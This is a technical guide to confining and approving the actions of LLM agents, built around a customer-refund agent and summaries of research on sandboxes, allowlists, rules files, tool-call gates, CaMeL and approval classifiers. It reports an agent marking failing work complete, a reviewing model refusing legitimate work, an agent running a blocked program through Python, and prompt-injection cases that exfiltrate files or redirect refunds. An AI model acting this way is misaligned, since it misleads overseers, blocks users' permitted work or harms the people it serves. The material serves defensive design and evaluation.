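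Confining an entire agent can make a product less reliable. Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside its virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. The company moved the agent's main loop outside but kept code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them needed to work with other programs on the host. Both changes had good reasons, but a customer who had checked only the original design would have been wrong about what the virtual machine enclosed. A team should check what is confined again after major updates.

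Some tools don't run on the customer's machines. In OpenAI's agent service, some tool servers connect from the customer's environment and others connect from OpenAI's service. A firewall around the customer's environment can't restrict the connections that OpenAI's service makes.

Vendors may present approvals and sandboxing together. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. An agent that asks before using the internet has an approval policy, but it may have no sandbox to stop it if someone approves the wrong request.

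### What an allowed destination permits

An agent with a working sandbox can still leak data through a site on its allowlist. Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included them. Outside researchers showed that an attacker could put hidden instructions and the key to the attacker's Anthropic account in a file placed in the user's folder. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist.

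Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a list of safe sites. It now advises developers to treat each entry as permission to use everything the site offers. It fixed this flaw with another proxy, which passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the credential issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works there.

Broad sites such as GitHub carry the same risk, because anyone can open an account there and receive files. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it can't inspect what the agent sends, and code in the sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting. For teams that need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic suggests a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. OpenAI runs Codex internally with a list of expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. That keeps the list short, but each approved site still adds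 to what the agent can do.

The refund agent's most dangerous destination is the payment service, which may let a caller issue refunds, pay suppliers and change bank details. If the team gives the agent a key with broad permissions, the agent can do any of these. The team should instead let the agent reach only a small in-house program that can issue refunds and do nothing else.

### Misuse of a permitted tool

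Even then, the sandbox can't distinguish a correct refund from an incorrect one, because both go to the same destination through the same tool.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that an attacker can steer an agent into misusing a capability it is meant to have. They treat the agent's access to tools and the point where its decisions become actions as two separate boundaries. For refunds, this means the team needs a check on each call as well as a sandbox.

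There is little evidence on how much protection each approach adds. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never compared isolation with access control on the same test. The refund agent has four narrow tools and no shell, so checks on each call probably matter more for it. A coding agent can run almost any program, and nobody can write a check for every command in advance, so it depends much more on its sandbox.

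### What isolation has cost in practice

In *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without a prompt because the operating system limits the damage they can do.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether staff read the remaining prompts more carefully. It also doesn't apply well to the refund agent, which handles most tickets without asking anyone, so the case for sandboxing that agent depends on the damage the sandbox prevents.

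Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, measured the drawbacks of a different kind of isolation, which separates the agent's tools from one another. They studied assistants that use apps from several developers. Normally a single model reads the descriptions and results of all the apps together, so a malicious app can influence how the model uses the others. In one test, a ride-sharing app contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare, and the model followed it.

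IsolateGPT gives each app its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program passes requests between apps and asks the user before one app shares data with another. The $10 trick failed against this design. Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark, and 20.2% succeeded against an ordinary version of the assistant. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, which always carried a warning. The protection therefore depends on users heeding the warnings.

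The isolated version completed the benchmark tasks as well as the ordinary one, but it was slower. Its extra time was under 30% for about three quarters of the 103 queries. That sounds modest, but 42 of the queries didn't use an app at all. The average times show where the delay occurred:

| Type of query | Number | Ordinary version | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
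| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much in a sample of a tenth of the queries. Wu and colleagues approved all permission requests automatically during the speed test, so the times don't include waiting for a person to approve them.

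Almost all the extra time for queries with several apps went on additional planning and retrieving memory. The paper's tests used GPT-4, which is now very old, and newer models would be faster, but a similar design today would still need that extra work unless its developers found a way to reduce it. The paper suggests some ways, such as keeping each app's copy of the model ready between queries. Restricting what code can reach adds much less delay than separating what the model reads, since a Firecracker virtual machine starts in an eighth of a second.

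### A confinement plan for the refund agent

The refund agent doesn't run shell commands, so a sandbox like Claude Code's would have nothing to enclose. But its harness opens attachments from strangers, and its tools reach customer records and money. The team could divide the work this way:

| Part | Where it runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A container with read-only program files | Contact the model's vendor, the ticket system and the company services listed below |
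| Attachment reader | A new virtual machine for each ticket, with no network | Read that ticket's attachments and return their text |
| Account service | Outside the container, with the database credential | Return the record of the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Refund service | Outside the container, with the payment key | Refund that customer's charges to the original card, within the $500 limit |
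| Reply service | Outside the container, with the email credential | Send plain text to that customer |

The harness, rather than the model, tells these services which ticket the agent is handling. Each service looks up the customer from the ticket, so the model can't switch to another customer by writing a different name or account number. The company still has to confirm who the customer is before the agent starts.

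Suppose a ticket arrives with an attachment containing hidden instructions to send a list of customers to a website and refund $400 to a new card. The attachment reader passes the text to the harness, and the model follows the instructions. But the agent has no tool for contacting the website, and the container has no route to it. The account service returns only the record of the person who wrote the ticket. The refund service doesn't accept a card number, so it can't pay the new card.

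The attacker might still persuade the agent to refund $400 that she paid but isn't owed. The refund service can catch some of these cases by checking for a duplicate charge or a cancelled plan, and staff can handle the rest. Confinement has reduced the risk from theft of everyone's data to a dispute over one customer's own payments. The running total is still necessary because the attacker could ask for several refunds below the limit.

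This arrangement should add little delay, because starting a virtual machine for the attachments takes much less time than a model needs to handle a typical ticket. The main drawback is the work of building and maintaining the three services. They also make the agent less flexible. For example, if a customer's card has expired and she needs the refund on a new one, the agent has to pass the ticket to staff.

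If the team later wants the agent to write code, perhaps to calculate partial refunds from a spreadsheet, that code should run in another disposable virtual machine with no network access or credentials. If the code damages files on that machine, the team can discard the machine or restore a saved copy, though neither would reverse a payment.

Anthropic notes that everything the agent reads goes to the company running the model, with or without a sandbox. The account service should therefore leave out customer data that the agent doesn't need, such as home addresses.

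Before using the agent with real customers, the team should test the boundary with a script in place of the model. The script can request another customer's record, a $501 refund and a connection to an unlisted website. All three requests should fail. A test that uses only the real model could miss an open route, because the model might refuse to try it. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the settings. Anthropic warns that its tool for enclosing the whole agent can start normally without the team's settings file, so a successful start doesn't prove that the intended limits are in place.

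### Questions for the vendor

If a vendor supplies the harness or the sandbox, the team should ask for written answers and check as many as it can in a trial account:

- Which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox? The answer should cover commands, file tools, web tools, tool servers and any helper programs.
- Is the sandbox on by default, and does the agent stop if the sandbox fails to start?
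- Who can allow an action outside it? A user, an administrator and a reviewing model are very different answers.
- Does the agent's code share a kernel with the host or with other customers' agents?
- Which files can the agent read by default, as well as change?
- Which network destinations can it reach, and can the team restrict what it does there, including which accounts it uses?
- Which credentials can the agent or its code read, and what could an attacker do with each one?
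- Do any tools connect from the vendor's own servers, where the customer's network limits don't apply?
- Can the team run its own tests against the boundary, and will the vendor announce changes to what it encloses?

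## Can risky capabilities be turned off without losing the feature's value?

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach. A team can also try to limit what the agent does inside the sandbox in three ways. It can remove a tool, so that a refund agent cannot change a customer's email address. It can narrow a tool, so that the agent can read an account but not edit it, or can run only approved commands. Or it can leave the tool unchanged and tell the model not to misuse it.

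Removing or narrowing a tool enforces a limit in a way that an instruction doesn't. Teams still rely heavily on instructions because they are quick to write and can express almost any rule.

### Which written rules software can enforce

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write standing instructions for Claude Code. A language model picked out 870 security rules and compared them with the product's built-in controls, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. These examples show the difference:

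| Written rule | Can a built-in control enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Don't run the command that displays stored credentials | Yes, a permission rule can block that command |
| Commit and push code only when asked | Yes, the product can ask the user before each such command |
| Publish the package only for a release | No, a rule can block publishing or always ask, but can't tell whether this is a release |
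| Never commit secrets | No, the built-in controls don't read what a commit contains |

A developer can't tell from the file which rules a control enforces. Even rules that began with "never" or "must" mostly lacked one. Some teams may enforce these rules in other ways that Yan didn't count, such as with a program that scans each commit for secrets.

The refund agent's $500 limit is easy to turn into code, but "Be generous to loyal customers who have had a bad month" is harder because someone has to judge which customers are loyal, what counts as a bad month and how much is generous.

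### A rules file tested against a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how a 278-word file of coding and security rules affects an agent's behaviour. Dhuri turned off the vendors' permission prompts and had four coding agents work on small software projects with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri published nine predictions and the analysis code beforehand.

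Three of the agents also faced four temptations: a forbidden way around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send an access token, and a recommendation to install a made-up package. For the first three, Dhuri built a gate that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

Behind the gate, the agents made forbidden requests in only 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. All five runs came from OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service rejected them in three of those runs.

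But an error in Dhuri's script put the gate in front of every run with the rules file and every run with no file. The study therefore can't show how often those agents would have succeeded without a gate, or whether the rules file would have stopped them. The formal verdicts were mostly inconclusive as well:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The file makes agents cross each of the four lines less often | No verdict on any of the four, because 15 runs per condition fell short of the required 20 |
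| The file reduces bugs | Inconclusive, because the checks found no real bugs with or without it |
| It reduces bugs more than a neutral file does | Not tested, because it depended on the result above |
| Its effect fades over later steps | Inconclusive |
| It lowers test scores by no more than five points | Inconclusive |
| It adds cost because of its length, not its rules | Partly supported, for Claude Code only |

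The rules file may even have helped. In all five runs without a file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the rules file, the token reached the service in none of five runs, although the gate blocked one attempt to use it. Other work suggests that instructions can have a large effect. In a study by Xu and Wu, cited by Dhuri, adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the existing code, rather than an outdated instruction file, from 4.2% to 91.4%.

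The clearest result was a loss of useful work. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. One rule required an idempotency key on any request that might be retried, and Codex CLI added one where the task hadn't asked for it. The other three agents interpreted the rule more loosely, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported the task complete even though it failed more than half of the hidden tests.

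Dhuri accepts that the strict reading was defensible, and the loss appeared in six small projects, each run only once. Still, a written rule may change the agent's work in ways nobody intended, without reliably stopping the action that worried the team.

### Nine controls, switched on and off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what the controls in real products prevent and what drawbacks they have. They gave six coding agents 23 programming tasks and planted malicious material where the agents would find it. In one task, a maintenance guide described deleting a job queue as a normal step in a repair. The user's request was always legitimate, and the agent could complete it without doing harm.

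Each control was tested on the same tasks, switched on and off where the product allowed both, with the other settings fixed. Every combination was repeated ten times, for 2,500 trials in all. Every agent used the same model, GLM-5.2.

Automatic checks scored the work and the attack separately. Task completion is the share of checks on the requested work that passed, so an agent got partial credit for unfinished work. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's intended effects that occurred. The table averages the products that ran with the control both on and off:

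| Control | What it does | Products | Task completion, off to on | Attack success, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Skips approval of actions | 6 | 77.1% to 95.4% | 29.2% to 95.6% |
| Network isolation | Blocks unauthorised connections | 6 | 90.9% to 66.4% | 57.1% to 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | Blocks lasting changes | 6 | 69.8% to 35.8% | 8.3% to 0.8% |
| Command allowlist | Permits listed commands | 6 | 99.2% to 97.7% | 98.1% to 50.0% |
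| Command denylist | Blocks listed commands | 4 | 94.6% to 99.8% | 41.7% to 1.3% |
| Path restriction | Limits which folders the agent can use | 4 | 81.6% to 81.9% | 95.0% to 46.9% |
| Tool permissions | Limits the use of tools from outside servers | 6 | 73.3% to 73.9% | 82.2% to 54.2% |
| Project trust | Restricts settings and instructions that come with an untrusted project | 5 | 100% to 80.0% | 75.3% to 40.3% |
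| Injection filter | Looks for suspicious instructions in what the agent reads | 1 | 85.0% to 83.1% | 26.7% to 23.3% |

Auto-approve is the only entry that removes a safeguard when someone turns it on. With it off, a separate model answered the permission requests, so the figures don't measure how well a person would have done. That model's refusals also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Qwen Code, for example, completed 50.0% of the checks with approvals on and 94.6% with approvals skipped.

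The results behind these averages varied widely between products. Path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, an open-source agent, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Customers can therefore learn little about how much protection they get from a vendor's statement that its product restricts paths. The loss from project trust came from Gemini CLI alone, which refused to start in an untrusted project. The other four products still completed everything, while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

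### Why some limits cost so much

Blocking a capability makes a feature less useful when the job and the attack both need that capability. In one of the network tasks, the agent had to install software packages from an online registry, and the installation also triggered a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. Network isolation kept Claude Code from reaching the registry, which stopped both the attack and the installation. Across the network tasks, 161 of the 162 checks that failed because of isolation required a connection. The agents' local work hardly changed.

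Read-only mode had the same problem. It made the agent fail 367 checks, 347 of which required a lasting change that a read-only agent can't make. Path restrictions barely interfered with the job because it needed files inside the project, while the attacks targeted files elsewhere.

The command denylist even improved completion. Some attacks tricked agents into copying a signing key into a report, which made the report fail its checks, and the denylist blocked that copying. A team shouldn't expect this gain when nobody is attacking.

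Denylists also stop only the commands that someone thought to list. An allowlist is stricter in principle, but a broad entry can still let a blocked program run. In one trial, Qwen Code's allowlist rejected a malicious program that the project's documents presented as a required check. The agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. The agent passed every check on the user's task, but all three of the attacker's intended effects also occurred. In another trial, the agent finished the task without running the program, so the program wasn't necessary for the task.

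In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) gave customer service agents in seven kinds of business permission to read records but not change them. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% overall. In telecom it stayed at about 75%, because those tasks rarely required a change, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A team whose agent only answers questions about accounts could therefore make it read-only without losing much of its value, but an agent that issues refunds would lose most of its value.

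Zhu and colleagues tested only one model in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, and another might resist more of the attacks or cope better with a blocked command. Every task contained an attack, so the completion figures combine the work a control disrupted with any damage it prevented. Each control had its own set of two to four tasks. The table therefore can't show that a denylist is better than an allowlist, or that read-only mode would lower completion by 34 points in another product. A team needs to test the controls on its own tasks to find out.

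### Checks before each tool call

If the job requires a risky tool, the team can still check each call with a gate such as ScopeGate. Many harnesses have a hook for this, a point where they pause before running a tool call so that another program can allow or block it.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system of this kind with a sample policy for refunds. The system denies a refund if the amount is over the limit, the currency is unsupported, the stated reason isn't on the approved list, or the policy is missing. Excluding the time to reach the server, the check took a median of 53 milliseconds, a short delay compared with the seconds a model may spend on a ticket.

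Uchibeke, whose company develops the system, also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 under the strictest policy. But the strictest policy permitted no actions and set a limit of $0, so it would have blocked every honest transfer too. The contest shows that a gate can block transfers even after someone has fooled the model, but not whether the agent would still be useful.

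Sankar and colleagues measured both. Their gate, LeanGuard, uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its policies contain three kinds of rule. A permit names something the agent may do, a requirement states a condition that must hold, and a forbid rules an action out. The gate decides as follows:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no check ends in an error)

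For example, a permit might allow this agent to issue refunds. The requirements might be that the charge belongs to this customer and that she has confirmed this exact refund. A forbid might block refunds on plans sold as non-refundable. If the account record is missing, the check ends in an error and the gate denies the call.

The gate takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of earlier events, so a sentence in a ticket claiming that a manager has approved the refund has no effect. Rules can also refer to past events, for example by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules, though the proof can't show that the rules match what the company wanted.

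They tested it on simulated retail, airline and telecom customers with five Qwen models, the largest of which is small by current standards:

| | No gate | Gate that only refuses | Gate that also explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation named the broken rule and suggested what to do next, such as asking the customer to confirm. When agents received it, the remaining loss of 1.8 points was small enough to be due to chance. Agents that received a refusal without an explanation often repeated the same call.

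Many refused calls were also nearly acceptable. The researchers later searched for small corrections to 252 calls that the gate had refused because of a wrong value, and found an allowed version of 88. In 64 of those, the correction was to send the refund to the original payment method. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar result with a different rule language on the same customer-service benchmark. When agents broke a rule, enforcement improved compliance and preserved task success.

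Writing the policy is the hard part. A model drafted LeanGuard's rules and people corrected them, and the rules cover only the parts of each company policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that systems which translate written policies into rules usually leave the translation to a model and don't validate the result. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that one such system, VeriGuard, verifies its policy code in advance but still uses a language model to fill in the facts at each check. A team should ask where a gate's facts come from, because a correct rule can still approve a bad refund if it's given a wrong fact.

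A gate on tool calls also can't stop harm done by the agent's words. Attacks that needed only a harmful reply still succeeded in 30.2% of LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, compared with 41.0% without the gate.

### CaMeL and the price of a guarantee

A gate judges each call after the model has chosen it. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which prevents untrusted text from choosing the calls at all. It builds on a 2023 idea of Willison's, to divide the agent between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

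1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside content. It writes a short program that lists every step.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

The design guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan, but the text can still influence which planned branch the program takes, and it can change a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, explains that this is why CaMeL needs a record of where values came from as well as the two models. For example, a policy can use that record to stop the program from emailing private data to an address that came from a web page.

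The refund agent would need an unusual version, because its user is the customer, whose ticket the company can't trust. The planner would have to work from the company's instructions alone. It might write a program that uses the second model to identify the disputed charge, looks for a matching duplicate, and either refunds it or passes the ticket to staff. A malicious ticket could give the program the wrong charge, but couldn't add a step to change the payout card. Nearly every ticket would get the same program, so the company could just as well write it once itself.

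CaMeL can make an agent less useful because it plans before reading. If a user says "do whatever the email asks", the steps depend on an email the planner hasn't read. Results depend heavily on the task. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL on summaries of web pages, where the plan was the same whatever the page said. No attack succeeded, and the agent still produced a usable summary of nine pages out of ten. In a test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks.

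Better models have reduced the loss in task completion but not eliminated it. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. Completion of professional tasks fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found that the guarantee fails between agents. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but the applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled that text safely as data. The coordinating agent pasted it into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email. Their fix passes instructions and data between agents separately. It stopped every attack in their benchmark but lowered scores on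 the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that benchmark without any protection, so the test can't show what CaMeL adds for a model that strong. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested. A guarantee is worth more when a single successful attack would do serious damage and attackers can keep trying.

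Some defences also make an agent more expensive to run because they use more tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for. *CapLite* (2026) reports that, in tests on small models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the unprotected agent. CapLite, a simpler design, let none through, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and used 17,100 tokens per task. Less restrictive defences let the agent complete more tasks, but the most useful of them, Progent, let 676 attacks succeed.

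### Splitting the refund tool

The refund agent has to handle refunds, but it doesn't need to move the money itself. The team can split the refund tool into "propose" and "pay", and give the agent only "propose". The agent then submits the disputed charge, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The refund service from the confinement plan, an ordinary program that already holds the payment key, decides whether to pay.

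This separates most of what the job needs from what an attacker wants. The job needs someone to read a rambling complaint and work out which charge it is about, which a language model does well. An attacker wants control over where the money goes, and "propose" has no field for that. The alternatives compare like this:

| Arrangement | A $40 duplicate charge | A hidden instruction to refund $400 to a new card |
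|---|---|---|
| Full refund tool, with the rules in the instructions | The agent pays it | The agent may pay it |
| No refund tool | Staff do all the work | The agent can't pay it |
| The agent proposes and staff pay | Staff check and pay it | Staff have to notice the problem |
| The agent proposes and a program pays | The customer gets it without staff time | The program can't pay a new card |

The service would still check the customer, the limit and the running total, and pay only the original card. When a proposal arrives, it would also:

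1. Confirm that nobody has already refunded the charge, and that the amount isn't more than the customer paid.
2. Check the reason against the records. For a duplicate, there must be two charges for the same plan and period.
3. Tell the agent which check failed, if one did.
4. Mark the refund as in progress before contacting the payment service.

The fourth step comes from LeanGuard. If the connection drops before the payment service replies, nobody knows whether the money went out. The program has already recorded the attempt, so a second proposal can't cause a second payment. Staff can then find out what happened.

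The program should also write the sentence that tells the customer about the payment. Otherwise the agent could promise her $300 that nobody has approved. The agent can write the rest of the reply, but the team still has to test it for false promises, which a check on payments won't catch.

The split makes the feature somewhat less flexible. Suppose the company gets 1,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 600 can be settled from the records alone, 300 need judgement, such as a complaint about poor service, and 100 are above the limit. An agent with the full tool might settle 900 without staff, while the split design settles 600. The team can recover some of the difference by giving the program more facts, such as the log of service outages, so that it can approve refunds for customers who lost access. Staff handle the rest, and the team has to decide whether the feature is still worth building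 for the requests it can settle.

Real tickets will have different proportions, so the team should measure them before it builds the rest of the product. It can take a few hundred old tickets, remove the personal details and run them through the test shop with the full tool and then with the split one. Comparing the results shows how much useful work is lost under the limit. The team should then repeat the test with malicious tickets added to see what harm the limit prevents.

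## Who should approve risky actions?

The refund program can pay only when the records are enough to decide a request. In the example of 1,000 monthly requests, that leaves 400 that need judgment. The team can give those decisions to a person, a reviewing model or a combination of the two. Letting the agent decide for itself is the worst option. In the *HarnessSecurity-Bench* trials, attacks succeeded more than three times as often when the products skipped approval.

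### How often people catch a dangerous action

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

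| Who stopped the command | Out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| The classifier | 937 (89.0%) |
| Both | 137 (13.0%) |
| At least one of them | 943 (89.6%) |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, rather than tracking the same people as they tired.

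Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

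Anthropic's usage data suggest that real users aren't very attentive either. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. They reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they do read those, but a user may reject a plan just because she wants the job done differently, rather than because she has found a danger.

A quarter of sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and in the rest, standing rules keep many prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs an interpreter for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI also let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox.

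Security researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links it to damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look harder when an agent requests permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, so actual habits are probably worse, but they suggest that people save their attention for requests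 that look serious.

Some users still supervise their agents, but in a different way. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and stepping in works reasonably well for code, which a developer can restore, but badly for a refund that has already left the company's account.

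### How classifier review works

In March 2026, Anthropic described the classifier used in Claude Code's auto mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan. In this mode, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless a narrow standing rule already allows them.

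The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because those could contain a prompt injection. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

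| | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases at Anthropic, so the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

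Trębacz and colleagues add that this kind of reviewer can't reliably catch a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where OpenAI's reviewer doesn't check.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

An independent test in the spring of 2026 produced a far worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 routine system administration requests. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The requests were legitimate, but many were ambiguous, and each environment contained similar items that the agent had no permission to touch. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and the cluster had other jobs with nearly the same name.

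The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 (81.0%) of the 142 actions that went beyond the request and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones. It raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect. A developer can undo an ordinary edit through version control, but that helps much less when the file controls a running system.

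But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it (70.3%), so the unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the gap. The tasks themselves explain more. A command to cancel a job looks routine even when it is the wrong job, and a reviewer has to look at the list of jobs to know whether it belongs to the user. Anthropic withholds that kind of information from the classifier to protect it from injections.

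Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then, partly in response to attacks by Apollo Research, a British safety company.

| Test | Risky actions | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
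| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 actions beyond a request, many of them ambiguous | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Apollo Research, reported August 2026 | Synthetic attacks placed in coding sessions | 12%, falling to 7% after changes | Not reported |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |

A miss rate therefore means little without a description of the actions it was measured on. The refund agent's likely mistakes resemble the ones in the independent test. It may confuse two customers called J. Martin, or refund the wrong one of two $40 charges, and either tool call would look normal. A model that reviews refunds needs the account record, which the harness should take directly from the database so that neither the agent nor the ticket can alter it.

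The team also has to check that refunds reach the reviewer. According to OpenAI, Auto-review in Codex examines a call to an outside tool only if the tool's description or the approval settings mark the call as needing approval. If the refund tool isn't marked that way, its calls can go through without review.

### Judging the effects of an action

Even a careful reviewer can't always tell from a command what it will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever clean-up steps a project defines, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

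Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a system called CAPER that runs the command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. CAPER saves a copy of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and any credentials that the command read.
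4. A reviewing model compares these effects with the user's task.
5. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked the agent to update a database. The command for doing so looked exactly like what the user wanted, but it also deleted three tables. The reviewer blocked the command because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

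Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. The first had 682 programming tasks in which carelessness, a planted instruction or the request itself could lead to harm. The second had 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run. Each of those tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | Harm in programming tasks | Harm in hidden-code tasks | Safe twins blocked |
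|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

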